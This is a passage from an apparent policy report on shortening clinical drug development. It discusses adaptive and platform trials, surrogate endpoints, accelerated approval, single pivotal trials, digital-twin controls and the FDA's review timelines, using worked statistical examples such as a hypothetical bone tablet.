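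Sponsors can also choose a rule that makes it easier to stop early. Stuart Pocock, another statistician, proposed using the same limit at every look, which is 2.18 for a trial with two looks. The trial would then stop halfway 59 per cent of the time and need 22 per cent fewer fractures on average, but if it ran to the end, it would need 10 per cent more.

Early looks can also end trials that are unlikely to succeed. If sponsors stopped every trial in which the placebo group was ahead at halfway, they would abandon half the trials of useless drugs but only about 1 per cent of trials of a drug with a ratio of 0.7. Since most drugs fail, this rule could free many patients and staff for other trials.

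### What early stopping costs

A trial that stops early tends to exaggerate the benefit. The bone trial can cross the limit of 2.80 at the halfway point only if the measured hazard ratio is about 0.65 or lower. If the true ratio is 0.7, every trial that stops early will report too large an effect. Their average hazard ratio would be about 0.59, a 41 per cent reduction in fractures instead of the true 30 per cent. A regulator who weighed that figure against the drug's side effects would judge the drug too favourably.

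Early stopping also leaves less evidence about harms. At the halfway look, the average participant in the bone trial has been in it for one year, compared with two years at the end, so the trial would have recorded about half as many strokes. There would also be less evidence about whether the benefit lasts, which matters for a drug like strontium ranelate, whose effect on spinal fractures seems to have faded by the fourth year. The sponsor can keep following participants after it announces the result, but the comparison ends once people on the placebo switch to the drug. The sponsor may have good reason to continue the trial after proving the benefit if the drug is a tablet that healthy people will take for years.

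### Changing the plan partway through

Re-estimating the sample size during a trial protects against a wrong guess about how much patients' results vary. Suppose the sponsor of a lung drug wants to detect a difference of 80 mL in lung capacity and assumes a standard deviation of 200 mL. The trial needs about 130 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If the standard deviation is really 250 mL, the chance drops below 75 per cent. Statisticians can measure the variation partway through, without knowing who received the drug, and raise the target to about 205 per group. Enlarging the trial makes it longer, but takes much less time than running a second trial because the first was too small.

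A trial that compares several doses can need fewer participants if it drops weak arms (groups receiving the same treatment) early. If three doses and a placebo were each planned to have 100 people, and the sponsor dropped the two weaker doses after the first 50 in each group, the trial would need 300 people instead of 400. At a steady pace of enrollment, it would fill in three-quarters of the time. The final analysis has to account for the possibility that the best-looking of the three doses is ahead partly by luck.

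A trial can also change how it assigns new participants, so that more of them receive the treatment that is doing best. This benefits the people in the trial, but it doesn't necessarily produce an answer sooner. With one drug and one control group, equal groups usually give the most information per patient. A trial that put three people on the drug for every one on the control would need a third more participants for the same precision. Shifting assignment helps more when a trial tests several drugs, because it directs patients away from the ones that are probably useless.

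All these methods need results to arrive while the sponsor can still change the trial. Consider a trial that measures bone density 24 months after treatment starts and takes one year to enroll everyone. When the first participant reaches the final scan, the last one joined a year ago, so the sponsor can no longer change how participants are assigned to treatments or enroll fewer of them. A planned analysis of half the results would come after two and a half years, and stopping then would save only six months of a three-year trial. In a trial to prevent Alzheimer's disease, the first outcomes might take ten years, so there would be almost no results to guide changes.

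### Joining Phases 2 and 3

In a seamless trial, the sponsor begins with a Phase 2 stage, often testing several doses, and picks one at a planned interim analysis. Enrollment then continues at the same sites for the Phase 3 stage, so the sponsor does not have to open them again. If the plan allows it, patients from the first stage count in the final analysis. Pfizer and BioNTech used a combined Phase 2 and 3 trial for their COVID-19 vaccine.

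This design removes a delay that doesn't depend on how fast a disease progresses. For rentosertib, 22 months passed between the main Phase 2a results and the first Phase 3 patient. If the company could have gone straight into Phase 3, the estimated approval date would be 2028 instead of early 2030. That would save about as much time as AI saved in finding the drug.

But the company would have needed the money for Phase 3 before it had the results that helped persuade investors. It would also have had to write the Phase 3 plan without knowing how patients responded to each dose. If early results show that the sponsor chose the wrong patients or the wrong outcome to measure, a seamless trial may have to stop and start again.

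### Sharing a control group

Four ordinary trials, each with 100 people on a drug and 100 on a placebo, need 800 people. A platform trial can compare all four drugs with one control group. To make the four comparisons just as precise, it needs 75 people on each drug and 150 in the control group, for a total of 450, or 44 per cent fewer. Each participant also has a one in three chance of receiving the placebo, instead of one in two.

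The control group is larger than each drug group because every comparison uses it. FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), a revised draft guidance, describes a scheme in which the ratio of their sizes is the square root of the number of drugs, so with four drugs the control group is twice as large as each drug group. A master protocol is a single plan that covers several linked studies, as in a platform trial.

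Sharing controls helps most when patients are scarce. In the earlier example of a rare cancer, 100 patients a year joined trials and each drug needed 200, so testing ten drugs took 20 years. If half the patients in each of those trials were controls, a platform testing all ten drugs at once would need about 870 patients, or just under nine years. That would more than double the number of drugs tested per year, but it would delay results for the drugs that would otherwise have been tested first. The first drug would wait nearly nine years for a result instead of two. Testing a few drugs at a time would be a compromise.

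Comparisons become unreliable if a platform trial uses earlier controls for a new drug. Suppose 26 per cent of patients on usual care die in spring but only 20 per cent die in autumn, because doctors have learned to treat the disease better. If researchers compared a useless drug that entered in autumn with the spring controls, it would seem to cut deaths by almost a quarter. The FDA therefore recommends using only controls who joined at the same time and could have been assigned to that drug. It allows rare exceptions, which sponsors have to justify early in their planning. Changing the share of patients assigned to each treatment during the trial can create a similar bias if patients' prospects change over time, so researchers have to compare people who joined in the same period.

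If one drug on the platform works, it may become part of usual care, and researchers then have to test the remaining drugs in patients who also receive it. As with the bone tablet, a better standard treatment can make the next improvement harder to detect.

A platform also takes longer to plan, and the FDA acknowledges that the added complexity can increase start-up time. The organisers have to agree on shared rules for several companies, write a consent form that covers every drug, and decide how to hide who is taking what when one drug is a tablet and another an injection. Most of this delay affects the first drug, because later ones can be tested at sites that are already open.

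The revised draft came out in June 2026 as part of Operation TrialBlazer, the government's wider effort to speed up American trials. Its main addition, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, is more detailed advice on basket trials, which test one drug in several diseases. The advice covers when results in one disease can support approval in a related one.

Comments on the draft guidance suggest that organisational problems may limit platform trials as much as statistical ones do. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA's revised master protocols guidance*, reports that a society representing more than 12,000 trial sites criticised the draft for ignoring contracts, staffing and ethics review at sites. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, objected to filing a new IND for each master protocol when the same company and FDA division already have one open for the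 drug. Ordinary trials face the same kinds of delay, and sharing a control group doesn't remove them.

### RECOVERY

RECOVERY, the British trial of COVID-19 treatments, is the best-known example of how fast a platform trial can be. Its chief investigators, Martin Landray and Peter Horby, drafted the protocol on 10 March 2020. They announced 98 days later that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives, according to The BMJ's *Covid-19*.

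*Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that the trial enrolled 11,303 patients between 19 March and 8 June. The trial randomly assigned 2,104 of them to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 22.9 per cent of the dexamethasone group and 25.7 per cent of the usual-care group had died (*Dexamethasone in hospitalized patients with covid-19* (2020)). After adjustment for age, the death rate was 17 per cent lower with the drug.

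The benefit depended on how ill patients were. *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* reports that 29.3 per cent of patients on ventilators died with dexamethasone and 41.4 per cent without it, so the drug prevented about one death for every eight such patients treated. Among patients who did not need oxygen, 17.8 per cent died with the drug and 14 per cent without it, and NEJM Journal Watch notes that it might have harmed them. A trial with a few hundred people could easily have missed this difference.

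The platform let investigators test several treatments at once. It started with four, and the control group was twice as large as each treatment group, as the James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform* explains. The investigators could also add treatments during the trial, as they did in May with plasma from recovered patients. Eleven days before the dexamethasone result, they reported that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine did not help.

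If all four of the original treatments had groups as large as dexamethasone's, the platform would need about 12,700 patients. Four separate trials with the same precision would need about 22,600. At RECOVERY's average pace of 140 patients a day, enrolling the extra 9,900 would take another ten weeks.

A much larger saving came from the fast start. The first patient joined nine days after the investigators wrote the protocol. Haynes, a member of the team, said in The Biomedical Scientist's *Which drugs work* that a year or 18 months would be normal. The emergency explains most of that difference, because ethics boards and hospitals put the trial ahead of other work. The investigators also saved time by keeping the trial simple. According to the University of Oxford, it had a single main outcome, death within 28 days, and few other measurements. The investigators chose drugs whose safety doctors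 already understood, so they did not need a Phase 1 trial.

The investigators closed the dexamethasone group because it had enrolled enough patients, so the result did not come from early stopping. An independent committee looked at the data every two weeks and could have recommended releasing them. The answer came quickly because a quarter of the control group died within 28 days. If the bone tablet trial had enrolled the same number of people, 6,425, all with weak bones, about ten of them would have had a fracture in that time.

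RECOVERY also saved time after the trial. Britain's National Health Service recommended dexamethasone within four hours of the announcement of the result, according to the University of Oxford. Doctors could prescribe it at once because it was an old drug that hospitals already stocked. A new molecule would have needed a marketing application first.

### I-SPY 2

I-SPY 2, an American platform for breast cancer drugs, has been running since 2010, so it is a better guide to ordinary drug development. Patients receive treatment for about six months before surgery, and pathologists then check whether any invasive cancer remains. The trial assigns more patients to the drugs that do best against their type of tumour. A drug leaves the platform once its chance of succeeding in a 300-patient Phase 3 trial, estimated with a statistical model, reaches 85 per cent.

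One treatment, a combination of the drugs veliparib and carboplatin, met that standard after 72 patients had received it. Among patients with triple-negative cancer, an aggressive form of the disease, the investigators estimated that 51 per cent of those who received the combination with standard chemotherapy had no invasive cancer left, compared with 26 per cent of those who received chemotherapy alone. An ordinary Phase 2 programme may involve several hundred patients, so the platform probably saved a good deal of enrolment time. The saving is hard to measure, however, because no separate Phase 2 trial tested the combination in the same kind of patients.

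The quick result did not show which of the two drugs was responsible. A Phase 3 trial with 634 patients later added a group that received carboplatin without veliparib. No invasive cancer remained in 58 per cent of that group, compared with 53 per cent of those who received both drugs and 31 per cent of those who received neither, so veliparib had added no benefit. The platform's result for the combination was correct, but a larger trial with another comparison was still needed to separate the effects of the two drugs.

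### Real-time and continuous trials

The FDA is trying to shorten the gaps between phases by seeing results sooner. Normally, trial sites send data to the sponsor, which analyses them and later submits them to the agency. In April 2026 the FDA announced two trials in which it would receive safety signals and outcomes as they occurred. AstraZeneca's is a Phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and Amgen's is a small early trial in lung cancer. The agency had already received and checked signals from the AstraZeneca trial, while Amgen was still choosing its sites.

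*FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said regulators would be able to see events such as a patient's fever or a shrinking tumour in real time. The agency argues that if regulators already know the results when a phase ends, the next phase could follow with little or no pause.

The saving can't exceed the length of the gaps, which is about 20 months out of ten years if IQVIA's recent figures are right. The actual saving would probably be much smaller. Regulators who see the data early can answer a sponsor's questions sooner, but the sponsor still has to raise money, make enough of the drug and open more sites. An IQVIA executive blamed the gaps mainly on problems inside companies, which faster reporting to the FDA would not solve.

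Continuous access also makes unplanned looks a problem again. Monitoring a trial for dangerous side effects is normal, but false positives would rise if the sponsor could repeatedly compare the two groups and stop when the drug was ahead. The FDA agreed with each company in advance on what the trial would report. In a large pivotal trial, the sponsor would also need stopping boundaries and a way to hide the comparison from its own staff and the trial's doctors.

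A wider pilot programme, which was due to choose its participants in August 2026, focuses on early-phase trials, although the method may help more in other trials. Clinical Leader's *The Sponsor Consensus* summarises an analysis of comments from 20 sponsors, all of which supported real-time review but saw less value in small first trials, where doctors already watch each participant closely. Paradigm Health, which wrote the analysis, supplies the software for the FDA's project. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that other commenters asked the agency for clear goals and measures of success. In November, Schell wrote in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* that it had not yet been shown whether real-time reporting would meaningfully shorten development.

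A more ambitious programme, SURPASS, aims to replace separate phases. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds experimental health research, launched it on 30 September 2026. Teams that include a drug company will compete for five years of funding to run trials that adapt continuously, share controls and use computer simulations. Daria Fedyukina, the programme's manager, told Owens (*HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*, 2026) that there was "no reason why we cannot cut timeline in half or more".

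Halving a ten-year path would save five years. Removing every gap would save less than two, so more than three would have to come from shortening the trials themselves or the review. That may be possible for a strong cancer drug, which can show its effect within months. But the bone tablet's trial would still have to wait for fractures or changes in bone density, even without a separate Phase 3.

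SURPASS also aims to use fewer patients. Doctors for America, a physicians' group, warns in *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026) that smaller trials could miss rare or delayed harms. It adds that continuous changes make results harder to interpret, and it wants the government to publish its standards for validating the simulations. If 1,500 people take a drug and none has a particular harm, the rule of three puts the highest plausible frequency of that harm at 0.2 per cent. With 500 people, it is 0.6 per cent. Among a million patients, that would be up to 6,000 cases instead of 2,000.

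## Can earlier, smaller or simulated evidence replace long follow-up?

A surrogate endpoint can save years of follow-up if past trials have shown that treatments which improve the marker also improve patients' health. Few markers are backed by such evidence, and collecting it can take longer than the trials it would shorten. Two other proposals are to approve drugs based on a single pivotal trial and to use computer predictions of how control patients would have fared. Both mainly reduce the number of participants, which can shorten enrollment, but each participant still has to take the drug for as long as before.

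### What makes a surrogate valid

A marker can predict who will fall ill without showing whether a treatment works. Suppose people with high levels of a certain protein in their blood die sooner. The protein may be harming the heart, in which case a drug that lowers it should help. But the same correlation would appear if a failing heart were releasing the protein, and then the drug would improve the blood test result without helping the heart.

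In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test of whether a marker can stand in for patients' outcomes. Researchers compare treated and untreated patients who have the same marker value. If their outcomes don't differ by treatment, the marker seems to capture the drug's whole effect. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, later work showed that this test can't support claims about cause. Patients who reach a given marker value with the drug may differ in other ways from those who reach it without the drug.

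Researchers now prefer to compare whole trials. They plot each randomised trial as one point, with the treatment's effect on the marker along one axis and its effect on the outcome along the other. If the points lie close to a line, the marker is a good guide to a new treatment's effect on the outcome. The usual measure of fit, R², is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the marker effects account for. Under *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people planning trials, protocols should include this trial-level evidence as well as the correlation among individual patients. Agencies that advise on coverage give trial-level evidence the most weight, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement*.

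Breast cancer patients with no invasive cancer left after drug treatment live longer than other patients. But *Timing and extent of response in colorectal cancer* reports that, across randomised trials, treatments' effects on this marker accounted for only 9 per cent of their effects on long-term prognosis. The marker alone would therefore be poor evidence that a drug prolongs life. I-SPY 2 uses it to choose drugs for Phase 3, which is reasonable because a Phase 3 trial can correct a wrong choice.

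Drug trials can measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks and strokes. The Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of an American town for decades, linked high blood pressure to heart disease, and later trials showed that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes. A drug can lower blood pressure within weeks, while a difference in heart attacks may take years to appear. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) notes that most of the drugs behind the fall in heart disease deaths reached the market because they lowered blood pressure or cholesterol.

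Heart rhythm drugs failed the same kind of test. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of higher risk, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its investigators randomly assigned only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded on the marker. In the part of the trial that tested encainide and flecainide, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug (8.3 per cent) died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 per cent). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated, and the investigators could not explain why.

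### Twelve years to qualify bone density

In the 1990s, researchers found that fluoride increased patients' bone density but did not reduce fractures, because it also made bone more brittle. According to IFP's *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, that result discredited bone density as a surrogate, although doctors still used it to diagnose osteoporosis.

In 2013 a group of academics started a project called SABRE to test it properly. They needed no new trials, because companies had measured both density and fractures in dozens of old ones. But the data belonged to many owners, some of which had merged or sold the rights, and the group had to negotiate for each set. Collecting and analysing the data took about five years. The FDA's qualification process took another seven, ending on 19 December 2025. The project's evidence came from 52 trials with more than 160,000 patients, according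 to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*.

For both spine fractures and other fractures, at least one measure of bone density had an R² above 0.65, which means that differences in density explain about two-thirds of the differences in how well drugs prevent fractures. IFP argues that fluoride was an exception because it changes the chemistry of bone directly, while almost all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build bone or break it down. *Treatment-Related Changes in Total Hip Bone Mineral Density Are Applicable to Trials* (2025) supports using density across drugs with different mechanisms. But the evidence comes from mechanisms that companies have already tried, so the link would be less certain if AI found an entirely new way to strengthen bone.

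The FDA qualified the change in hip density over 24 months. IFP expects density trials to need only 500 to 1,000 people and to last less than 18 months, but they can't be that short with 24 months of follow-up. The table compares a density trial of 1,000 people with the fracture trial of 10,000 from the earlier examples. Both enroll 5,000 people a year.

| True hazard ratio for fractures (illustrative) | Fracture trial | Density trial | Effect of using density |
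|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.7 years | 2.2 years | 3.5 years shorter |
| 0.7 | 2.9 years | 2.2 years | 8 months shorter |
| 0.5 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 8 months longer |

The surrogate saves the most time for weak drugs and none for a drug that halves fractures, but it always reduces the number of participants needed. IFP estimates that it could cut the cost of a trial from $500 million or more to less than $100 million. That saving may determine whether a small company can run the trial.

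A smaller trial also reveals less about harm, such as the strokes that led Merck to abandon odanacatib. At the stroke rate in Merck's trial, 1,000 women followed for two years would have about ten strokes, far fewer than the 424 needed to detect the harm reliably. The safety guideline ICH E1 still calls for about 1,500 people to take a drug like the bone tablet before approval, and a density trial of 1,000 women split into two equal groups would give it to only 500.

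### Approval before the outcome is known

Under accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate marker that has not been validated but is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The sponsor must then run a confirmatory trial while patients are already taking the drug.

Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* describes a study of 46 that the FDA granted between 2013 and 2017, each with at least five years for its confirmatory trial. The FDA had converted 63 per cent to regular approval, 22 per cent were no longer on the market, and the other 15 per cent were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* found a similar pattern among 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020, with 57 per cent confirmed, 18 per cent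 withdrawn and 26 per cent undecided.

Conversion to regular approval does not always mean that patients live longer or feel better. Only 43 per cent of the 46 had shown either benefit (Axios, *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit*, 2024). *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined 77 confirmatory trials that led to regular approval. In 25, patients on the drug lived longer. The other 52 again relied on surrogates, and a survival benefit emerged for only seven more drug uses over the next five years or so. Some of the remaining drugs may still prolong life, because a trial can miss that effect if control patients switch to the drug when their cancer grows.

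For 102 cancer drug uses that the FDA eventually converted from accelerated to regular approval, the median time between the two approvals was 3.1 years. That is close to the three years of development time that Brown and colleagues associated with accelerated approval. For many drugs, then, the programme moves the wait to after approval instead of removing it, which still greatly benefits patients with a fatal disease if the drug works.

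It is less clear whether confirmation is getting faster. One analysis found that the median time to confirmation fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, while the study described by AACR found a rise from 1.6 to 3.6 years within 2013–2017. The apparent fall is partly due to the 2024 cutoff, because a drug approved in 2022 could count as confirmed by then only if its trial finished within two years. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tended to be confirmed fastest, so a long delay is a sign that a drug may be less beneficial.

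When the marker turns out to be wrong, many people may already have taken the drug. RAPS reports on a study of five cancer drug uses that companies withdrew after negative Phase 3 trials, a median of 46 months after approval. In that time, the drugs made up 26 per cent of the treatments that patients in the study started. Confirmatory trials can also be slow to recruit, because patients have little reason to risk a placebo when a doctor can prescribe the drug. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* describes this as a particular problem in rare diseases other than cancer. Recent guidance therefore recommends having the confirmatory trial under way, and ideally fully enrolled, before approval.

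### Which diseases attract research

Shorter trials also affect which treatments companies try to develop. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before human trials begin, so long trials leave less time to sell the drug without competition. For qualifying companies, the law restores only half a year of patent life for each year of trials, up to five years in all. Managers may also prefer quicker returns. Budish and colleagues measured how much trial length affects the development of cancer treatments.

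Researchers sorted cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer, then compared the number of trials in each group with how long its patients usually survive. Trials must last longer when patients survive longer, because investigators usually have to wait for deaths. One prostate cancer trial took 3 years in patients whose disease had spread, while another took 18 years in patients whose disease had not. Across all the groups, each ten-point increase in the percentage of patients surviving five years went with 8.7 per cent fewer trials. There were more than 17,000 trials for cancers that had come back, but only about 500 aimed at preventing cancer.

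That pattern might arise because early cancers offer fewer scientific opportunities, rather than because long trials discourage research. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where the FDA accepts blood counts and similar measures as surrogates. Surrogates supported 92 per cent of approvals for these blood cancers, compared with 53 per cent for other cancers. At equal survival rates, blood cancers had 112 per cent more trials than other cancers. The difference falls to 78 per cent after adjusting for the number of patients, and to 59 per cent after adjusting for years of life lost. The extra trials were in blood cancers with long survival, where a surrogate saves the most time. Where patients died quickly, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers, which makes it less likely that the extra trials arose because blood cancers are easier to study.

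Teslo cites an estimate, based on this comparison, that reaching the market one year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 per cent. She describes the 112 per cent as extra private investment, but it refers to the number of trials, and public bodies paid for about three-quarters of the trials whose funder was known. Privately funded trials fell more steeply than publicly funded ones as survival rose, though. All six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer had relied on surrogate endpoints or public money.

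Budish and colleagues also estimated that Americans diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer wait for other cancers. The plausible range is very wide, from about 70,000 to 1.7 million. They assumed that other cancers had surrogates as good as those for blood cancers, and that more trials would have improved survival by as much. The number of trials is also only a rough measure of spending, since one Phase 3 trial can cost as much as dozens of small ones.

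Teslo expects the same incentive to shape how companies use AI. If drug candidates become plentiful but trials stay slow, companies will invest in diseases such as advanced cancer, where results come quickly, and neglect ageing and other slow conditions even more.

### One pivotal trial instead of two

Since 1997, the law has allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, according to Glance's *New FDA policy shifts to single pivotal trial standard for NDAs* (2026). The June 2026 draft guidance makes this exception the normal starting point. Comments are due by 22 September, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The draft is not binding on the FDA, and it asks sponsors to agree their approach with the agency before the single trial begins.

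The change saves a lot of time only if the two trials would have run one after the other. Suppose the sponsor of the bone tablet expects a hazard ratio of 0.7 and plans two trials, each enrolling 10,000 people at 5,000 a year. Each trial takes 2.9 years, so running both at the same time also takes 2.9 years. Cancelling one saves no time by itself. If its sites recruit for the other trial, enrollment takes one year instead of two, and the result comes about six months sooner.

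Even those six months may disappear, because a new kind of drug with no strong supporting evidence needs a highly persuasive trial. Under the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. To match the protection of two trials, a single trial would need about 640 fractures instead of 331. That would take 2.9 years with 20,000 participants, as long as the two trials would take, or 4.3 years with 10,000. The FDA has not said it would require this much evidence.

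Running one trial instead of two saves more time when patients are scarce. If 100 people with a rare cancer join trials each year and each trial needs 200, filling two trials takes four years, while filling one takes two years. For common diseases, the main gain is freeing patients, staff and money to test other drugs.

If a single trial's design favours the drug, for example because a side effect reveals who is taking it, a stricter threshold won't fix the problem, and more participants will only make the wrong answer look more certain. The FDA notes that two trials with different designs protect against this better than two identical ones. It may also ask for a second trial if the first leaves out some of the people who would use the drug, or for a larger or longer one if there is too little evidence on safety.

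### Simulated and outside control groups

In a clinical trial, a digital twin is a prediction of how a particular participant would fare without the new drug. A model trained on the records of earlier patients makes the prediction from the participant's age, test results and scans at the start of the trial. The trial still has a randomised control group, but statisticians use the predictions to remove some of the variation between patients that would otherwise hide the drug's effect.

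If the predictions have a correlation ρ with the actual outcomes, they account for a share ρ² of the variance. The number of participants needed is proportional to the variance that remains, so

participants needed with predictions = (1 − ρ²) × participants needed without them

In the earlier example of a lung drug, each group needed about 130 people to detect a difference of 80 mL when individual results had a standard deviation of 200 mL. With a correlation of 0.5, the remaining standard deviation is 173 mL and each group needs 98 people. Each group needs 118 people at a correlation of 0.3 and 66 at 0.7. A sponsor could instead shrink only the placebo group. At a correlation of 0.5, a trial with 130 people on the drug and 78 on the placebo would be as precise as the original.

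Statisticians already adjust for simple predictors such as age, so the benefit of AI should be measured against a trial that makes those adjustments. If ordinary adjustment achieves a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome and an AI model raises it to 0.5, the trial needs 11 per cent fewer people than it would with ordinary adjustment, and 25 per cent fewer than with no adjustment.

Needing fewer participants shortens enrollment but not follow-up. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each. If enrolling all 320 would take a year and predictions cut the number needed to 240, the trial would finish three months sooner, but the last patient to join would still need 52 weeks of treatment.

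Predictions help much less with rare events, because chance plays a larger part. Suppose women in the bone trial have an average fracture risk of 2 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of two percentage points between women. Even a model that predicted every woman's risk exactly would explain only about 2 per cent of the variance in who breaks a bone that year, because fractures depend so much on chance events such as falls. Using its predictions would cut the trial's size by about 2 per cent.

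A poor model wastes effort in such a trial but does not make a useless drug look effective, because patients are still randomly assigned to the drug or the placebo. That protection is lost if the sponsor drops the control group and compares treated patients only with predictions, or with records of patients outside the trial. The lung trial would need only half as many people or fewer, and every participant would receive the drug. But any difference between the trial's patients and the outside group could be mistaken for an effect of the treatment.

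Fracture rates among women who took a placebo in past osteoporosis trials varied more than threefold. If a trial gave an ineffective tablet to women like those with the lowest rate and compared them with records of women with the highest, the tablet would appear to prevent 70 per cent of fractures. A model trained on records of such poorly matched patients would produce the same error.

The FDA's draft guidance accepts control groups from outside the trial when doctors know the normal course of the disease well and the two groups closely match, including in their other treatments. The outcome must be objective, and the effect must be so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. If AI produces much stronger drugs, more of them will have effects that large. Outside controls will work far better for a drug that shrinks tumours that never shrink on their own than for one that prevents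 fractures.

### Markers that AI might find

AI could look for better surrogates in scans, blood samples and the results of old trials. Researchers have already used repeated blood tests from men with advanced prostate cancer to calculate how fast their tumours were growing. According to *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, this growth rate was associated with survival, and a trial with only 50 people per group would have had an 80 per cent chance of predicting a survival benefit.

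Validating a marker takes much longer than finding a promising one. Each completed trial adds only one point to the plot of marker effects against outcome effects, and only after its outcome is known. Researchers also need trials of treatments that work to different degrees. In a disease like Alzheimer's, where nearly every drug has failed, there are few benefits for a marker to predict. IFP expects that validating entirely new markers could take several decades under the current system, since even bone density took 12 years when all the data already existed.

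Stored samples could reduce the need to wait for new follow-up. If a company kept blood from a trial that ended ten years ago, researchers could measure a new marker in it today and compare the result with what happened to the patients. AI could then test thousands of possible markers against the same outcomes. Some would fit by chance, so researchers would have to check the best ones in other trials. Someone would also have to persuade the owners to share their samples, which is the kind of negotiation that slowed SABRE.

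A surrogate endpoint is most needed in trials of treatments for ageing, where there is the least evidence to validate one. Epigenetic clocks estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA, and some of them predict the risk of death. However, this is a correlation among individuals, like the one between extra heartbeats and death, and a drug might reset the marks without repairing the damage that comes with age. To validate a clock as a surrogate, researchers would need to test several treatments that change it, in trials long enough to show whether people live longer.

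Researchers could start with older people. In the earlier example, a trial in 10,000 people aged 80 took about two years to show that a drug lowered the death rate by a fifth. Ten such trials, run side by side on different treatments, would need 100,000 volunteers. If some of the treatments worked, the trials could provide the first real evidence about a clock's reliability within a few years. The results would still not show that the clock was reliable for people who start treatment at 40, because changes that matter at 80 may not be the ones that matter earlier. A trial in 40-year-olds would take about 19 years. If regulators approved a drug for healthy people of that age because it slowed a clock, people could take it for most of those 19 years before anyone knew whether it helped them live longer.

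## What can regulators gain by reviewing faster and asking for less before trials begin?

If the FDA reviewed every new drug in two months, a typical drug would reach patients about ten months sooner. HHS estimates that simpler requirements before the first human trial might save another six to twelve months. Neither reform shortens the years of enrollment and follow-up in human trials. The reforms also carry different risks, because a faster review gives FDA staff less time to examine the same evidence, while lighter requirements reduce the evidence they receive.

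### The review clock

The FDA has had two review speeds since 1992, when it agreed to time limits under a law on the fees drug companies pay it. It aims to finish a standard review in 10 months and a priority review in 6, according to FDA's *Priority Review*, a guide for patients. The agency reserves priority review for drugs that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition.

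The FDA's review period for a new molecule starts 60 days after the application arrives, because the agency first checks whether the application is complete enough to review. The deadlines are therefore 12 months after arrival for a standard review and 8 months for a priority review, as Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates* explains. The FDA can add three months if the company sends major new information during the review. It aims to meet the deadline for 90 per cent of applications, and a refusal counts as meeting it.

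The bone tablet would probably get a standard review, since several osteoporosis drugs already exist. If its sponsor applied in January 2027, it could expect an answer by January 2028. During that year, reviewers would check the sponsor's analyses, inspectors might visit its factories, and the sponsor would answer questions.

### The priority voucher

In June 2025, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced a programme that tested how much the agency could shorten its reviews. A company with a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher would get a decision one to two months after filing a complete application. To qualify, its drug had to serve at least one of the five priorities listed in FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. These included meeting a large unmet medical need, making drugs more affordable and moving production to the United States.

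Companies with vouchers could submit parts of an application early and had more contact with FDA staff. The reviewers then discussed their findings with a council of senior officials, modelled on the meetings at which hospital specialists discuss a cancer patient. The FDA centre responsible for the drug still made the decision.

The FDA gave vouchers to 22 drugs and had approved 12 of them by November 2026, according to a Reuters report summarised by McGovern (2026) in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. Several won approval at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. A saving that large is plausible mainly for drugs that would have had a standard review, because shortening that review from 12 months to two saves ten months, while shortening a priority review from eight months to two saves only six.

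Nobody outside the FDA can easily tell how many reviews met the target. CSPI (2026), a consumer group that opposed the programme, found that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the FDA announced the voucher. That average doesn't show how long the reviews took, because a voucher could arrive before the company had finished its application or when the review was nearly over. The FDA approved one cancer drug, zenocutuzumab, three days after announcing its voucher. Early in the programme, Reuters reported that several reviews had fallen behind schedule. Two outside experts found this reassuring because it suggested that reviewers would not rush a doubtful drug.

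Some of the time saved came from doing work before the review clock started. *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA's CNPV program* (Craven, 2026) describes a public hearing in June 2026 at which a Merck executive said early talks with reviewers, particularly about manufacturing, had helped. Johnson & Johnson's representative said informal discussions had resolved questions efficiently, but that the company had to commit staff early and answer quickly.

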